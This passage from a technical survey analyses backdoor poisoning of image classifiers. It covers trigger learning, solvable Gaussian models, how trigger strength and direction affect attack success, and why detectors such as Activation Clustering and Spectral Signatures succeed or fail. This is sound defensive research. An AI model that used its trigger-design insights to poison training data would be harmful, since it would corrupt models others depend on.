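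The argument starts from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If a trigger raises a unit's input to 50, a disturbance of 3 in either direction keeps the input positive, whereas the same disturbance can push an input of 1 below zero, where the unit stops passing it through. Units that respond strongly to the trigger should therefore behave linearly. The published proof uses the measured scores to support this, so its derivation of the hyperplane depends on the experiments.

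Zhang, Cheng and colleagues score linearity using the 3% of units in each layer that contribute most on poisoned samples. They add random noise to this sub-network's input and fit a linear regression that predicts the changes in each layer's output from the changes in its input. The score is the share of the variation in those output changes that the regression explains, so 1.00 means a perfectly linear response.

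A linear response does not imply a gap between poisoned and clean samples. An entirely linear network would score 1.00 even if its representations mixed the two groups completely.

### Angles, linearity and detection rates

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measure the angle between the average loss gradient over a batch of poisoned samples and the average over a batch of clean ones. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at epoch 100, along with the share of poisoned samples that four detectors caught. All four look for unusual structure in the representations. Tang and colleagues proposed one of them, SCAn, in *Demon in the Variant*.

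| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 79° | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 75° | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic (patch) | 74° | 0.99 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Input-aware (patch) | 71° | 0.99 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
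| Blended image | 73° | 1.00 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 72° | 0.77 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DFST (filter) | 64° | 0.79 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| WaNet (warping) | 65° | 0.82 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Invisible | 70° | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lira (invisible) | 73° | 1.00 | 98% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
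| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues count an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal for deep networks. They cite *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), which found that the gradients of successive tasks become more orthogonal as networks get wider. That trend does not justify a particular cut-off, and gradients 70 degrees apart still have a cosine of 0.34. In a network with 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, two random directions would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90.

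A network trained without poison is a more useful comparison. Its angle was 42 degrees, almost the same as for the composite trigger, which combines ordinary objects. The other twelve attacks had much larger angles, so their gradients were less aligned with the clean ones, though not perpendicular to them. (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues do not specify what replaced the poisoned batch in the unpoisoned network.)

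The angle also depends on things other than the trigger. In the unpoisoned network it rose from 31 to 42 degrees between epochs 10 and 100, so some of the similar rise in poisoned networks may be unrelated to the backdoor. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smoother function, the angle for the BadNets patch fell from 79 to 47 degrees. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, so a backdoor does not require a large angle.

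The measured angle also differs slightly from the one in the theorems. The theorems use gradients of the output for individual pictures, while the measurement uses averaged gradients of the loss. Loss gradients depend on the network's errors as well as its representations, and in the average, errors on clean pictures from different classes can partly cancel.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say that attacks with higher linearity show greater separation in the representations and are therefore easier to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeats their conclusion that defences struggle most against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The table's results for the four detectors give little support to this. TrojanNN has a perfect linearity score, yet Spectral Signatures caught none of its samples. SIG scores only 0.77,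 and three of the four detectors caught all of its samples.

If we average the four detection rates for each attack, the averages have a correlation of about 0.24 with linearity. Without the composite attack, the correlation is −0.04, so the apparent relationship depends on that one attack.

The detection rates may also be very imprecise. For nearly all the CIFAR-10 attacks, the rates for Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE come in steps of 20 percentage points. These steps and the reported false alarms are consistent with a test on just five poisoned and 1,000 clean pictures. If so, detection rates of 60% and 100% differ by only two detected pictures.

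Two variants of the warping attack used the same trigger, but neither linearity nor angle predicted in which one the poisoned samples would separate from the clean ones. In one variant, the training set also contained pictures with random noise patterns and correct labels. Linearity was 0.84, the angle was 61 degrees, and Activation Clustering caught all the poisoned samples. In the other, the attacker kept the network's weights close to those of an unpoisoned network. Linearity and angle were both higher, at 0.91 and 66 degrees, but Activation Clustering caught none of the poisoned samples.

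### How much of the picture survives

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to estimate what the network keeps from a poisoned picture, which the learning speed and the angle do not show. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information bottleneck in the title is the idea that a good representation compresses the input while keeping what is needed to predict the label.

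Mutual information is awkward to measure in an ordinary network. If every picture gets a slightly different representation, the representation identifies the picture exactly, and the mutual information is always the logarithm of the number of pictures. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 inside the network during both training and measurement. The noise makes pictures with nearly identical representations indistinguishable, so the mutual information roughly reflects how many distinguishable groups the network forms.

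They estimated the information with InfoNCE, a method that trains a second network to tell true pairs of picture and representation from mismatched ones. The easier this is, the more information the representation contains about the picture. To check the method, they also used it to estimate the information between the trigger and the label, which they could calculate exactly. The estimate was 0.1929 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), and the true value was 0.1936.

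When 10% of CIFAR-10 images carried a patch, the representations of poisoned samples retained more information about the images than those of the clean classes did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding both the trigger and the original content. In their t-SNE plots, the poisoned samples quickly form their own cluster, which later splits into sub-clusters that the researchers also attribute to the original content.

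The trigger can't account for the extra information, though, because every poisoned picture has the same patch, which doesn't help tell one from another. The extra information more likely comes from the content, since the poisoned pictures come from all ten classes and vary more than the pictures of any one class. The result is still useful evidence against the simplest shortcut explanation, in which the network erases this content.

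Other triggers gave different results:

- Blended pictures formed a small, compact cluster away from the target class, and their information fell almost to zero. This fits the shortcut explanation much better.
- Warped pictures were mixed with clean ones at first and later formed a loose cluster. They kept more information than the blended pictures.
- Clean-label pictures were scattered at first and then merged into the target class.

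The clean-label result differs from the clear separation that Qi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class, compared with about 3% in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and the added noise may also affect how a network arranges its samples. The poison rate mattered for the warping attack too, where lowering it from 10% to 1% reduced the information in the warped samples almost to zero.

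Liu and colleagues also combined their measurements into a stealth score, which is lower when the target class's information develops more like that of the clean classes. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the conspicuous patch scored best at 0.28, followed by warping at 0.40, the blended image at 0.44, and FTrojan, a nearly invisible trigger that changes the image's frequencies, at 0.55. They conclude that the patch integrates more smoothly into the model than many triggers that people can hardly see.

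Poisoned samples can be integrated in this sense and still lie far from clean ones, because the score compares amounts of information, not distances. The patched samples formed a distinct cluster in Liu and colleagues' plots, and all four detectors in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' table caught them. Most of the patch's advantage comes from the part of the score that concerns the network's predictions. On the part that concerns the pictures, the patch did no better than the blended image (both 0.39) and worse than warping (0.33).

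### Label smoothing as a test of cause

*LS2* (Peng, Yang and colleagues) uses learning speed to widen the separation. It builds on label smoothing, which replaces a label that is 100% one class with a slightly mixed one. With ten classes and a smoothing rate α of 0.2, the labelled class gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02.

They prove that smoothing adds a term to the ordinary loss. For *K* classes and a sample labelled *y*, it is

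(α/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*w*<sub>*y*</sub> − *w*<sub>*k*</sub>) · *f*(*x*).

This term grows with the lead of the labelled class, so it stops the lead from growing without limit. For α = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the labelled class leads each of the others by log(0.82/0.02), or about 3.7. For α = 0.05, the best lead is about 5.3. Two otherwise similar samples with the same label therefore have different ideal positions if their smoothing rates differ.

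LS2 gives each sample its own rate, α. For the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, it trains with α = 0.1 and records each sample's margin, which is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. It then averages each sample's margins over these epochs and sets its α between 0 for the lowest average and 0.2 for the highest. If poisoned and clean samples differ in average margin, they get different rates, and the rest of the training should push them apart.

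Peng and colleagues tested it on two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to reduce the separation. The table shows the share of 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 samples that each detector removed.

| Detector | Attack | Ordinary training | Same smoothing for all | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Adaptive blend | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Activation Clustering | Adaptive patch | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
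| Spectral Signatures | Adaptive blend | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | Adaptive patch | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| SPECTRE | Adaptive blend | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| SPECTRE | Adaptive patch | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

LS2 clearly helps two of these detectors, but this does not show that differences in learning speed cause the separation in ordinary training. LS2 uses learning speed only to decide how to change each sample's label, and different training targets are enough to split a class. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues split each clean class into random halves and gave them rates of 0.1 and 0.7. The halves formed visibly separate groups, although there was no trigger and no systematic difference in learning speed.

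Uniform smoothing also produced much of the improvement, and nearly all of it for SPECTRE on the adaptive patch. Peng and colleagues' argument does not explain this, because uniform smoothing applies the same correction to poisoned and clean samples. For SIG, however, uniform smoothing cut the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed from 100% to 2.6%, while LS2 kept it at 100%.

The margins also seem to contradict the finding of Li, Koren and colleagues. For seven of eight attacks, the average margin of the poisoned samples stayed below that of the clean ones, which suggests that the poisoned samples were harder to learn. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the measure used. They argue that the loss involves only the output for the given label, whereas the margin also depends on the highest score among the other labels, and that a poisoned image of a horse still gets a high score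 for "horse", which lowers its margin.

But the usual cross-entropy loss also depends on the runner-up. A loss of 0.01 requires the labelled class's logit to exceed every other by at least 4.6, so samples that reach almost zero loss within two epochs should soon have large margins. The number of poisoned samples is a more likely explanation. Peng and colleagues used 150 or 500, while Li, Koren and colleagues used 5,000 and found that the loss falls more slowly at lower poison rates.

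If so, the network does not always learn the trigger early, and poisoned samples can separate from clean ones even when it does not. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, the blended trigger and the invisible, sample-specific trigger both had low margins. Their poisoned samples were still visibly separate from the clean ones, and SPECTRE removed 74% of those with the blended trigger and 99% of those with the sample-specific trigger. A more direct test of whether early learning causes the separation would be to add the poisoned samples only after the network has learned the clean classes, keep the labels and loss unchanged, and measure whether the gap shrinks.

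## What exactly solvable models say about learning a trigger

It is hard to isolate why a deep network responds to a trigger through experiments, because changing one part of training usually changes others. We can calculate the response in a small enough mathematical model. Several such models share a basic setting of two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, and a small third cloud of poisoned samples.

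### Two classes and a poisoned cluster

Seddik and Seddik solve a version in which the attacker takes a fraction π of the source-class samples, adds a trigger α*v* to each and gives them the target label.

| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target class | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned samples | π/2 | μ + α*v* | −1 |

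The unit vector *v* is the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. All three clusters have the same covariance Σ. Since π is a share of the source class, the poison rate is π/2. If π is 2%, then 1% of the training set and about 2% of the target class are poisoned.

The results depend mainly on two distances, *S* and *z*, both measured in standard deviations of the clean data. *S* is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either centre. The best possible classifier has a clean accuracy of Φ(*S*), the share of a standard bell curve below *S*, so *S* = 1.5 gives 93%. The distance *z* is how far the trigger moves a sample. It equals α√(*v*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*v*), which is α divided by the standard deviation along *v* if the data vary in that direction independently of the others. The results below assume that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between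 the classes.

In the input, the centres of the poisoned cluster and the clean target class are already 2*S* apart in the class direction and *z* apart in the trigger direction. The model therefore can't explain where a gap comes from, but it can show whether training uses the trigger direction.

### Fixed features

Suppose the classifier is linear, with score *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *c*, and training minimises the squared difference between score and label on unlimited data. A negative score means the target class. When poison is rare, the weight in the trigger direction is proportional to π*z*, because more poison (π) and a larger shift (*z*) strengthen the correlation between that direction and the label. At test time the trigger moves a sample by *z* in this direction, so the score changes in proportion to π*z*².

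For rare poison and strong triggers, the attack success rate approaches

Φ(−*S* + ((1 + 2*S*²)/*S*) × π*z*²/(π*z*² + 2)).

Since π and *z* appear only as π*z*², the attacker can make up for less poison with a stronger trigger. The strength needed grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup>, so with 100 times fewer poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger.

### A learned feature

Seddik and Seddik then add one nonlinear feature:

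*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + (β/2)(*u* · *x*)² + *c*.

The feature responds to the direction *u*, and the model gives it weight β. Without poison, β is zero because the squared feature does not help distinguish two symmetric classes. With poison, if *u* is the direction that best detects the trigger, the squared feature is about *z*² larger on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and training gives it a weight proportional to π*z*². At test time, the trigger again raises the squared feature by about *z*², so the score changes in proportion to π*z*⁴.

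The formula for attack success keeps its form, with π*z*⁴/(π*z*⁴ + 4) as the last factor. The trigger strength needed now grows only as π<sup>−1/4</sup>, so with 100 times fewer poisoned samples, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. The table lists the *z* needed for 90% attack success when *S* = 1.5.

| Poisoned share of the source class | Fixed features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
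| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

These values come from the limiting formulas. At 1% poison, the exact solution for the learned feature requires a *z* of nearly 8, so the scaling law is only approximate there.

Seddik and Seddik suggest that this mechanism helps explain why a nearly constant number of documents can poison language models of different sizes. But even their more favourable law requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned fraction falls. The exponent of 1/4 also depends on the feature being squared. By the same reasoning, a feature that grew with the cube of the trigger would give an exponent of 1/6.

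Learning the direction matters because a fixed feature would probably overlap too little with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik find that the squared feature helps the attacker more than the linear weights only if its overlap with the trigger is at least about π<sup>1/4</sup> of the maximum, or 0.32 when π is 1%. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an overlap of only 0.018.

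But this argument is about a single neuron. A model with about 4.7 million squared features in different random directions could reproduce the square along any direction of a 3,072-dimensional space, including the trigger's, by choosing how to weight them. Given unlimited data, it could then detect the trigger quadratically without learning any features. The result therefore shows that learning features lets a small model detect the trigger, but not that every network with fixed features follows the π<sup>−1/2</sup> law.

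The proof also fixes *u* at the ideal direction instead of deriving it from training. When Seddik and Seddik trained *u* together with the other weights at π = 10%, its overlap with the ideal direction was 0.95 at *z* = 4 but only 0.64 at *z* = 16. Attack success was still within 3 percentage points of the best any direction could achieve.

### Checks on image data

Seddik and Seddik checked the laws on the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with the learned feature and −1/2 without it.

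Seddik and Seddik ran these checks on artificial samples, not on the pictures themselves. For each pair, they estimated the class means and covariance, then drew 10,000 samples from Gaussian distributions with those values. The agreement shows that the formulas hold for realistic covariances and finite samples, but not that photographs follow Gaussian distributions.

According to the theory, clean accuracy should also be the same with and without the learned feature when poison is rare. But on MNIST with π at 1%, it was 97% with the feature and 85% without, and this difference is unexplained. Attack success rates for a trigger of strength 1 were 97% with the feature and 15% without. Something other than the trigger detector must differ between the two models, and it may account for part of the gap in attack success.

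In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained two versions of a neural network, one with nearly fixed features and one with features that could change. The second version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. They don't describe the network or its training, so it is hard to judge how far the result supports the theory.

### When a stronger training trigger backfires

An attacker can use one trigger strength in training and another at test time. For example, a sticker on a road sign has to stay small, but the attacker can make the trigger stronger in the training pictures. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for linear classifiers in the same Gaussian setting. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of training samples, so data stay limited relative to the dimension.

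For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the class difference, they find that the average weight the classifier gives to the trigger direction is

*A*α/(*B* + *C*α²),

where α is now the training strength. If φ is the poison rate, the constants are

*A* = φ*q*(1 + 2(1 − φ)*m*), *B* = 1 + *m* and *C* = φ*q*(1 + (1 − φ)*m*).

The alignment terms *m* and *q* measure how clearly the class difference and a trigger of strength 1 stand out from the variation in the clean data. They also account for regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The weight grows in proportion to α when α is small, shrinks as 1/α when α is large, and peaks at α = √(*B*/*C*).

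With a poison rate of 5% and *m* = *q* = 1, we get *A* = 0.145, *B* = 2 and *C* = 0.0975, so the peak is at √20.5, or about 4.5. The last column of the table shows how strong the test trigger must be to bring the average source sample to the boundary, where the attack succeeds half the time.

| Training strength | Weight on the trigger direction | Test strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 6.5 |
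| 2 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 6.9 |

The weight on the trigger shrinks as the training trigger gets stronger, because a stronger trigger needs less weight to give the poisoned samples their label. In this example, when the training trigger is very strong, the ordinary content of a poisoned sample contributes about −0.49 to its score, so the trigger has to contribute about 1.49 for the total to reach the target label's value of 1. Once the trigger is strong enough, doubling its strength halves the weight needed. With logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, the weight also shrinks, because a sample that the model classifies confidently has little influence on training.

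This qualifies the strong-signal explanation of Tran and colleagues. Training builds a response to the trigger that can outweigh the rest of the image, but it stops strengthening that response once the poisoned samples fit their labels. In this model, a stronger trigger moves the poisoned samples farther from the clean ones in input space but changes their scores by at most 1.49.

The peak is consistent with Seddik and Seddik's finding that stronger triggers generally work better. The weight in their linear model also rises and then falls, but they use the same trigger strength in training and testing. The trigger's total effect is therefore its strength times the weight, which keeps growing towards a limit.

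Flynn and colleagues also find that a stronger training trigger improves clean accuracy. Poisoned samples resemble the source class but have the target label, so they pull the classifier away from the class difference. This pull weakens when the trigger makes them easy to classify. In the example, the weight on the class difference rises from 0.45 at strength 1 to 0.49 at strength 20. With unlimited data, this increase would hardly affect accuracy, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. With limited data, the classifier also learns random noise from the training set, and a larger weight on the class difference reduces the relative effect of that noise. In their calculation for aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the learned noise accounts for about 20% of the variance in the scores.

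The predictions were tested on a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish the same two classes, with 5% of the data poisoned by a 2 × 2 patch in the corner. The patch's training strength ranged from 0 to 1.5, while its test strength stayed at 0.5. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. The predicted pattern therefore also occurs in a deep network, but the theory covers only linear classifiers, so the experiment doesn't confirm that its explanation applies to deep networks.

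### Directions that clean data leave unused

In the formula of Flynn and colleagues, the trigger's direction affects the weight on the trigger only through *q*, and a larger *q* always increases that weight. If regularisation is negligible and the data vary along *v* independently of other directions, then *q* is 1 divided by the variance along *v*. For a given strength, the best direction is therefore the one in which clean data vary least, because a weight in that direction adds little noise to the scores of clean samples. In the example with training strength 2, halving the standard deviation along *v* raises *q* from 1 to 4 and the weight from 0.12 to 0.33.

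The formulas of Seddik and Seddik also imply that directions of small variance are easier for the attacker, since *z* is larger when the standard deviation is smaller. They write the opposite in their text, but this appears to be a slip. In their experiments, they placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest for the attacker.

Flynn and colleagues tested the prediction on the ResNet-18 with 20 trigger directions, ranging from the lowest to the highest variance in the pictures. With a trigger strength of 0.5 in both training and testing, the attack worked best in the low-variance directions. These directions are mostly fine patterns, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values.

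Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular kind of classifier. In their setting the attacker adds the same shift to a random fraction ρ of all samples, whatever their class, and gives them the target label. Their bounds concern statistical risk, which is the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones. If the gap is measured as an absolute difference and the trigger is long enough relative to the distance between the classes, then

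risk on clean inputs ≤ (*R* + *H*)/(1 − ρ) and risk on triggered inputs ≤ (*R* + *H*)/ρ.

Here *R* is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained on. *H* is the probability that a clean sample lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger direction (for the class where this is more likely). *H* thus reflects how much clean and triggered data can overlap. If the clean data are normally distributed in that direction and the trigger is 12 standard deviations long, *H* is 0.27%. With ρ at 5%, *H* adds about 0.3 percentage points to the bound for clean inputs and 5.4 to the bound for triggered ones.

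Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, both risks shrink at least as fast as the risk of a model trained on clean data. For Gaussian data and a fixed ρ, this requires a trigger whose length grows in proportion to √(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of training samples. The trigger must lengthen because the overlap has to shrink as fast as the model's ordinary error, but it needs to lengthen only slowly because the tails of a Gaussian fall off very quickly. Going from 1,000 samples to a million multiplies the required length by only about 1.4. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds by this definition.

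Their simulation supports the role of direction less clearly than it seems to. In two dimensions, the attack worked best when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction, but this direction was also perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so either property could explain the result.

They also compared real attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that warping and two adaptive attacks change low-variance dimensions relatively more than a patch does. They take this as evidence that these attacks are more effective. But the ordinary patch already succeeded almost every time in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so another attack has little room to do better.

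### One poisoned sample

The bound for triggered inputs is of little use when poison is very rare, because dividing by ρ multiplies the risk by *n* when only one of *n* samples is poisoned. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that one sample can still be enough to plant a backdoor. The proof is simple when clean data leave a direction unused. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, some corner pixels may always be black.

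Let *v* be the unused direction, and let the poisoned sample be α*v* with the label +1. It contains only the trigger, with no ordinary picture behind it. We can write the weights of a linear classifier as *g* + *sv*, where *g* is perpendicular to *v*. Clean samples have no component along *v*, so their scores depend only on *g*, while the score of the poisoned sample is *s*α. The loss of a regularised support vector machine then splits into two independent parts:

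[½‖*g*‖² + *k* × (loss on clean samples)] + [½*s*² + *k* max(0, 1 − *s*α)],

where *k* sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. The first part is exactly the problem of training on clean data alone, so the poisoned classifier treats every clean input as the clean one would.

The second part is smallest when *s* is the smaller of *k*α and 1/α. If α is at least 1/√*k*, the poisoned sample scores exactly 1. An attacker can then raise any input's score from −3 to above zero by adding a trigger slightly more than three times as long as the poisoned sample. The weight *s* rises with α until α reaches 1/√*k* and then falls as 1/α. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern for many poisoned samples.

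If the data leave no direction unused, the attacker can choose a random one, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to every clean sample. The poisoned sample must then be long enough to outweigh the small overlaps with all *n* clean samples. For 10,000 samples with 3,072 dimensions, the guarantee that the attack works with roughly 99% probability requires a poisoned sample about 900 times as long as the longest possible clean sample. Pixel values have a limited range, so such a sample could not be a real picture. The paper reports complete attack success on real data sets with much shorter poisoned samples, but it does not study whether a defender could detect them.

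### A race between the trigger and the class features

A direction can also be available to the trigger because it does not help predict the label in clean data, even if clean data vary along it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyses such a case in a two-layer network that applies the same filters to every patch of an image.

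Each picture has one patch with a class feature, which is one of *K* equally common vectors, and the other patches contain noise. The attacker replaces one noise patch with a trigger vector perpendicular to all *K* features. Each training step changes a filter by a sum of contributions along the class features, the trigger and the noise. A filter can therefore grow in the trigger's own direction, which the gradient angles in the previous section were meant to detect.

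Early in training, a filter's response *g* to the trigger grows approximately as

d*g*/d*t* = (share of poisoned pictures) × ‖trigger‖² × *g*².

The growth is slow at first and then accelerates sharply. Since the initial response is proportional to the trigger's length, the time until this acceleration is proportional to 1/(poison rate × ‖trigger‖³). For a class feature, the corresponding time is about *K*/‖feature‖³, because each feature appears in only one picture in *K*. The network therefore learns the trigger first if

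(‖trigger‖/‖feature‖)³ is much larger than 1/(poison rate × *K*).

With ten features and 5% poison, the right side is 2, so the two times are equal when the trigger is about 1.3 times as long as a feature. With 1% poison, the trigger has to be about 2.2 times as long as a feature for them to be equal. The calculation ignores constant factors, so these values only illustrate the trend. Li and Liu prove that, under stricter conditions, the network learns the trigger before the class features and reaches both high attack success and high clean accuracy.

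This is consistent with the results of Li, Koren and colleagues, whose networks learned the poisoned samples early, and learned them faster when the attack was stronger or the poison rate was higher.

Li and Liu used MNIST to test how attack success depends on the amount of training data. With 2% poison, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of triggered digits when the training set had 2,000 pictures and on 99.3% when it had 10,000. The lowest tested poison rate that gave more than 95% success fell from 4% with 4,000 pictures to 2% with 10,000. These rates correspond to 160 and 200 poisoned pictures, so the number of poisoned pictures seems to matter more than their share. Seddik and Seddik's model can't show this, because it assumes unlimited data and includes only the share. But Li and Liu kept the other training settings the same, so the networks trained on larger sets probably also took more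 training steps.

### From a trigger feature to a gap in the last hidden layer

These models explain why training would create a dedicated trigger feature. The trigger predicts the label, and clean data have only a small component in its direction, so responding to it barely reduces accuracy on clean data. But a dedicated feature does not guarantee a gap between poisoned and clean samples in the last hidden layer. For example, a network might have a bird feature that equals 8 on clean birds and a trigger feature that equals 8 on poisoned horses, with each zero otherwise. If the last hidden layer keeps both features, the clean birds are at (8, 0) and the poisoned horses at (0, 8), about 11 units apart. If one more layer adds the two features, both groups are at 8, and the network's predictions can be the same as before.

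We can't predict from these models which arrangement a deep network will learn, because the models have no later layers that could learn to merge the features. In Seddik and Seddik's model the trigger feature feeds directly into the score, and Li and Liu fix the weights of their second layer. When Li and Liu trained a network on CIFAR-10, the poisoned samples and the clean samples of the target class formed separate groups, but this result doesn't follow from their theorem.

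The one-poison paper follows samples through many layers, but only for wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. In such a network, each layer of ReLU units reduces the angle between two inputs. A poisoned and a clean sample that start 90 degrees apart are at about 71 degrees after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. Pairs of clean samples also move closer together, so the poisoned group may still stand out. But random layers do not widen the angle between poisoned and clean samples, so if it grows with depth in a trained network, training must be responsible.

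## How detectors turn separation into a test

A gap between poisoned and clean samples helps a defender only if an algorithm can find it without knowing which samples are poisoned. With most detectors that search a training set, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the representations of the training samples, sorts them by label and looks within each class for signs of a second group. The defender then removes the suspicious samples and trains a new network on the rest. The detectors differ in what counts as a sign of a second group, and each works only if the representations have a particular geometry.

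### Two compact clusters

Activation Clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, relies on the poisoned and clean samples of a class forming two compact clusters. It first reduces each representation to 10 numbers using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. K-means then splits the class into two clusters to minimize the average squared distance between each sample and its cluster's centre.

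Because k-means divides every class in two, the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poison. The quickest check is to compare the clusters' sizes. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, unpoisoned classes split fairly evenly, at worst 30% to 70%, while poisoned classes usually split into poisoned and clean samples. A slower check worked best. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses that network to classify the cluster's samples. If most of them get a label different from their training label, they were probably mislabelled. Clean-label poison can pass this check because its images are correctly labelled.

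Activation Clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of samples in a test on handwritten digits, where 10% of each class consisted of marked pictures of the preceding digit. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. This all-to-all attack left no clean class for comparison, but Activation Clustering does not need one because it examines each class separately.

A small poisoned share is a greater difficulty. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out that k-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the clean samples follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Cutting them in half lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by 2/π, or about 0.64. Splitting off a poisoned share ε at distance *d* lowers it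 by ε(1 − ε)*d*². For the second division to be the better one, the poison must be at least 2.7 standard deviations away if it makes up 10% of the class, 4.7 if it makes up 3%, and 8 if it makes up 1%. (These figures ignore the ICA step, which usually rescales the data.)

The quantity ε(1 − ε)*d*² is also the variance that the poison adds to the class along the line between the two means. Several other detectors depend on it but compare it with different things.

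Guo and colleagues replace k-means with a density-based algorithm, which groups points in crowded regions separated by sparse ones. It does not fix the number of clusters in advance and handles unequal cluster sizes better. But clean classes also split into several clusters, so the defender needs a way to recognise the poisoned one. For each cluster, Guo and colleagues take the difference between its centre and the centre of a few trusted samples of the same class. They then add this difference to clean representations from the other classes. If the network now assigns most of these representations to the class under test, Guo and colleagues treat the cluster as poisoned.

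This check depends on the trigger shift being nearly fixed, since one vector has to move representations from many classes. The vector differs from the trigger shift because it starts from the clean samples of the target class, while the trigger shift starts from the pictures the attacker marked.

### The direction of greatest variance

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, works only if the difference between the poisoned and clean means dominates the covariance of the class. It subtracts the class mean from every representation and finds the direction *v* of greatest variance. Each sample's outlier score is its squared projection onto *v*. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores. A defender who doesn't know the target class has to remove that many samples from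 every class.

By the earlier lemma, this works if the squared distance between the means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the limit on each group's variance. If 5% of the class is poisoned (ε = 0.05), that is a distance of about 11σ.

A gap this large adds so much variance that *v* must point largely along it. At least two-thirds of the squared distance between the means remains after projection onto *v*, so the projected means are at least 2σ/√ε apart. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*k*² of any group lies more than *k* standard deviations from its mean. With *k* = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean, so when ε is small, a cut-off about halfway between the means sorts nearly all the samples correctly. A version of the lemma for finite samples replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the distance required before projection to about 14σ when ε is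 5%.

Chebyshev's inequality covers every distribution, so these distances are larger than many distributions require. If both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a distance of 6 is more than enough for a poisoned share of 5%. The poison raises the variance along the line between the group means from 1 to 2.7, which makes it the direction of greatest variance, and the two groups hardly overlap along it.

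In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tran and colleagues, one round of removal left at most 7 of 500 poisoned pictures in the target class. With 250 poisoned pictures, it left up to 57. When 57 remained, attack success after retraining still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

Hayase and colleagues got much worse results from the same method when they used a different one-pixel trigger. With 250 poisoned pictures, attack success was 89% before the removal and 88% after. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the method had discarded clean pictures and left the poisoned ones in place.

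### Whitening

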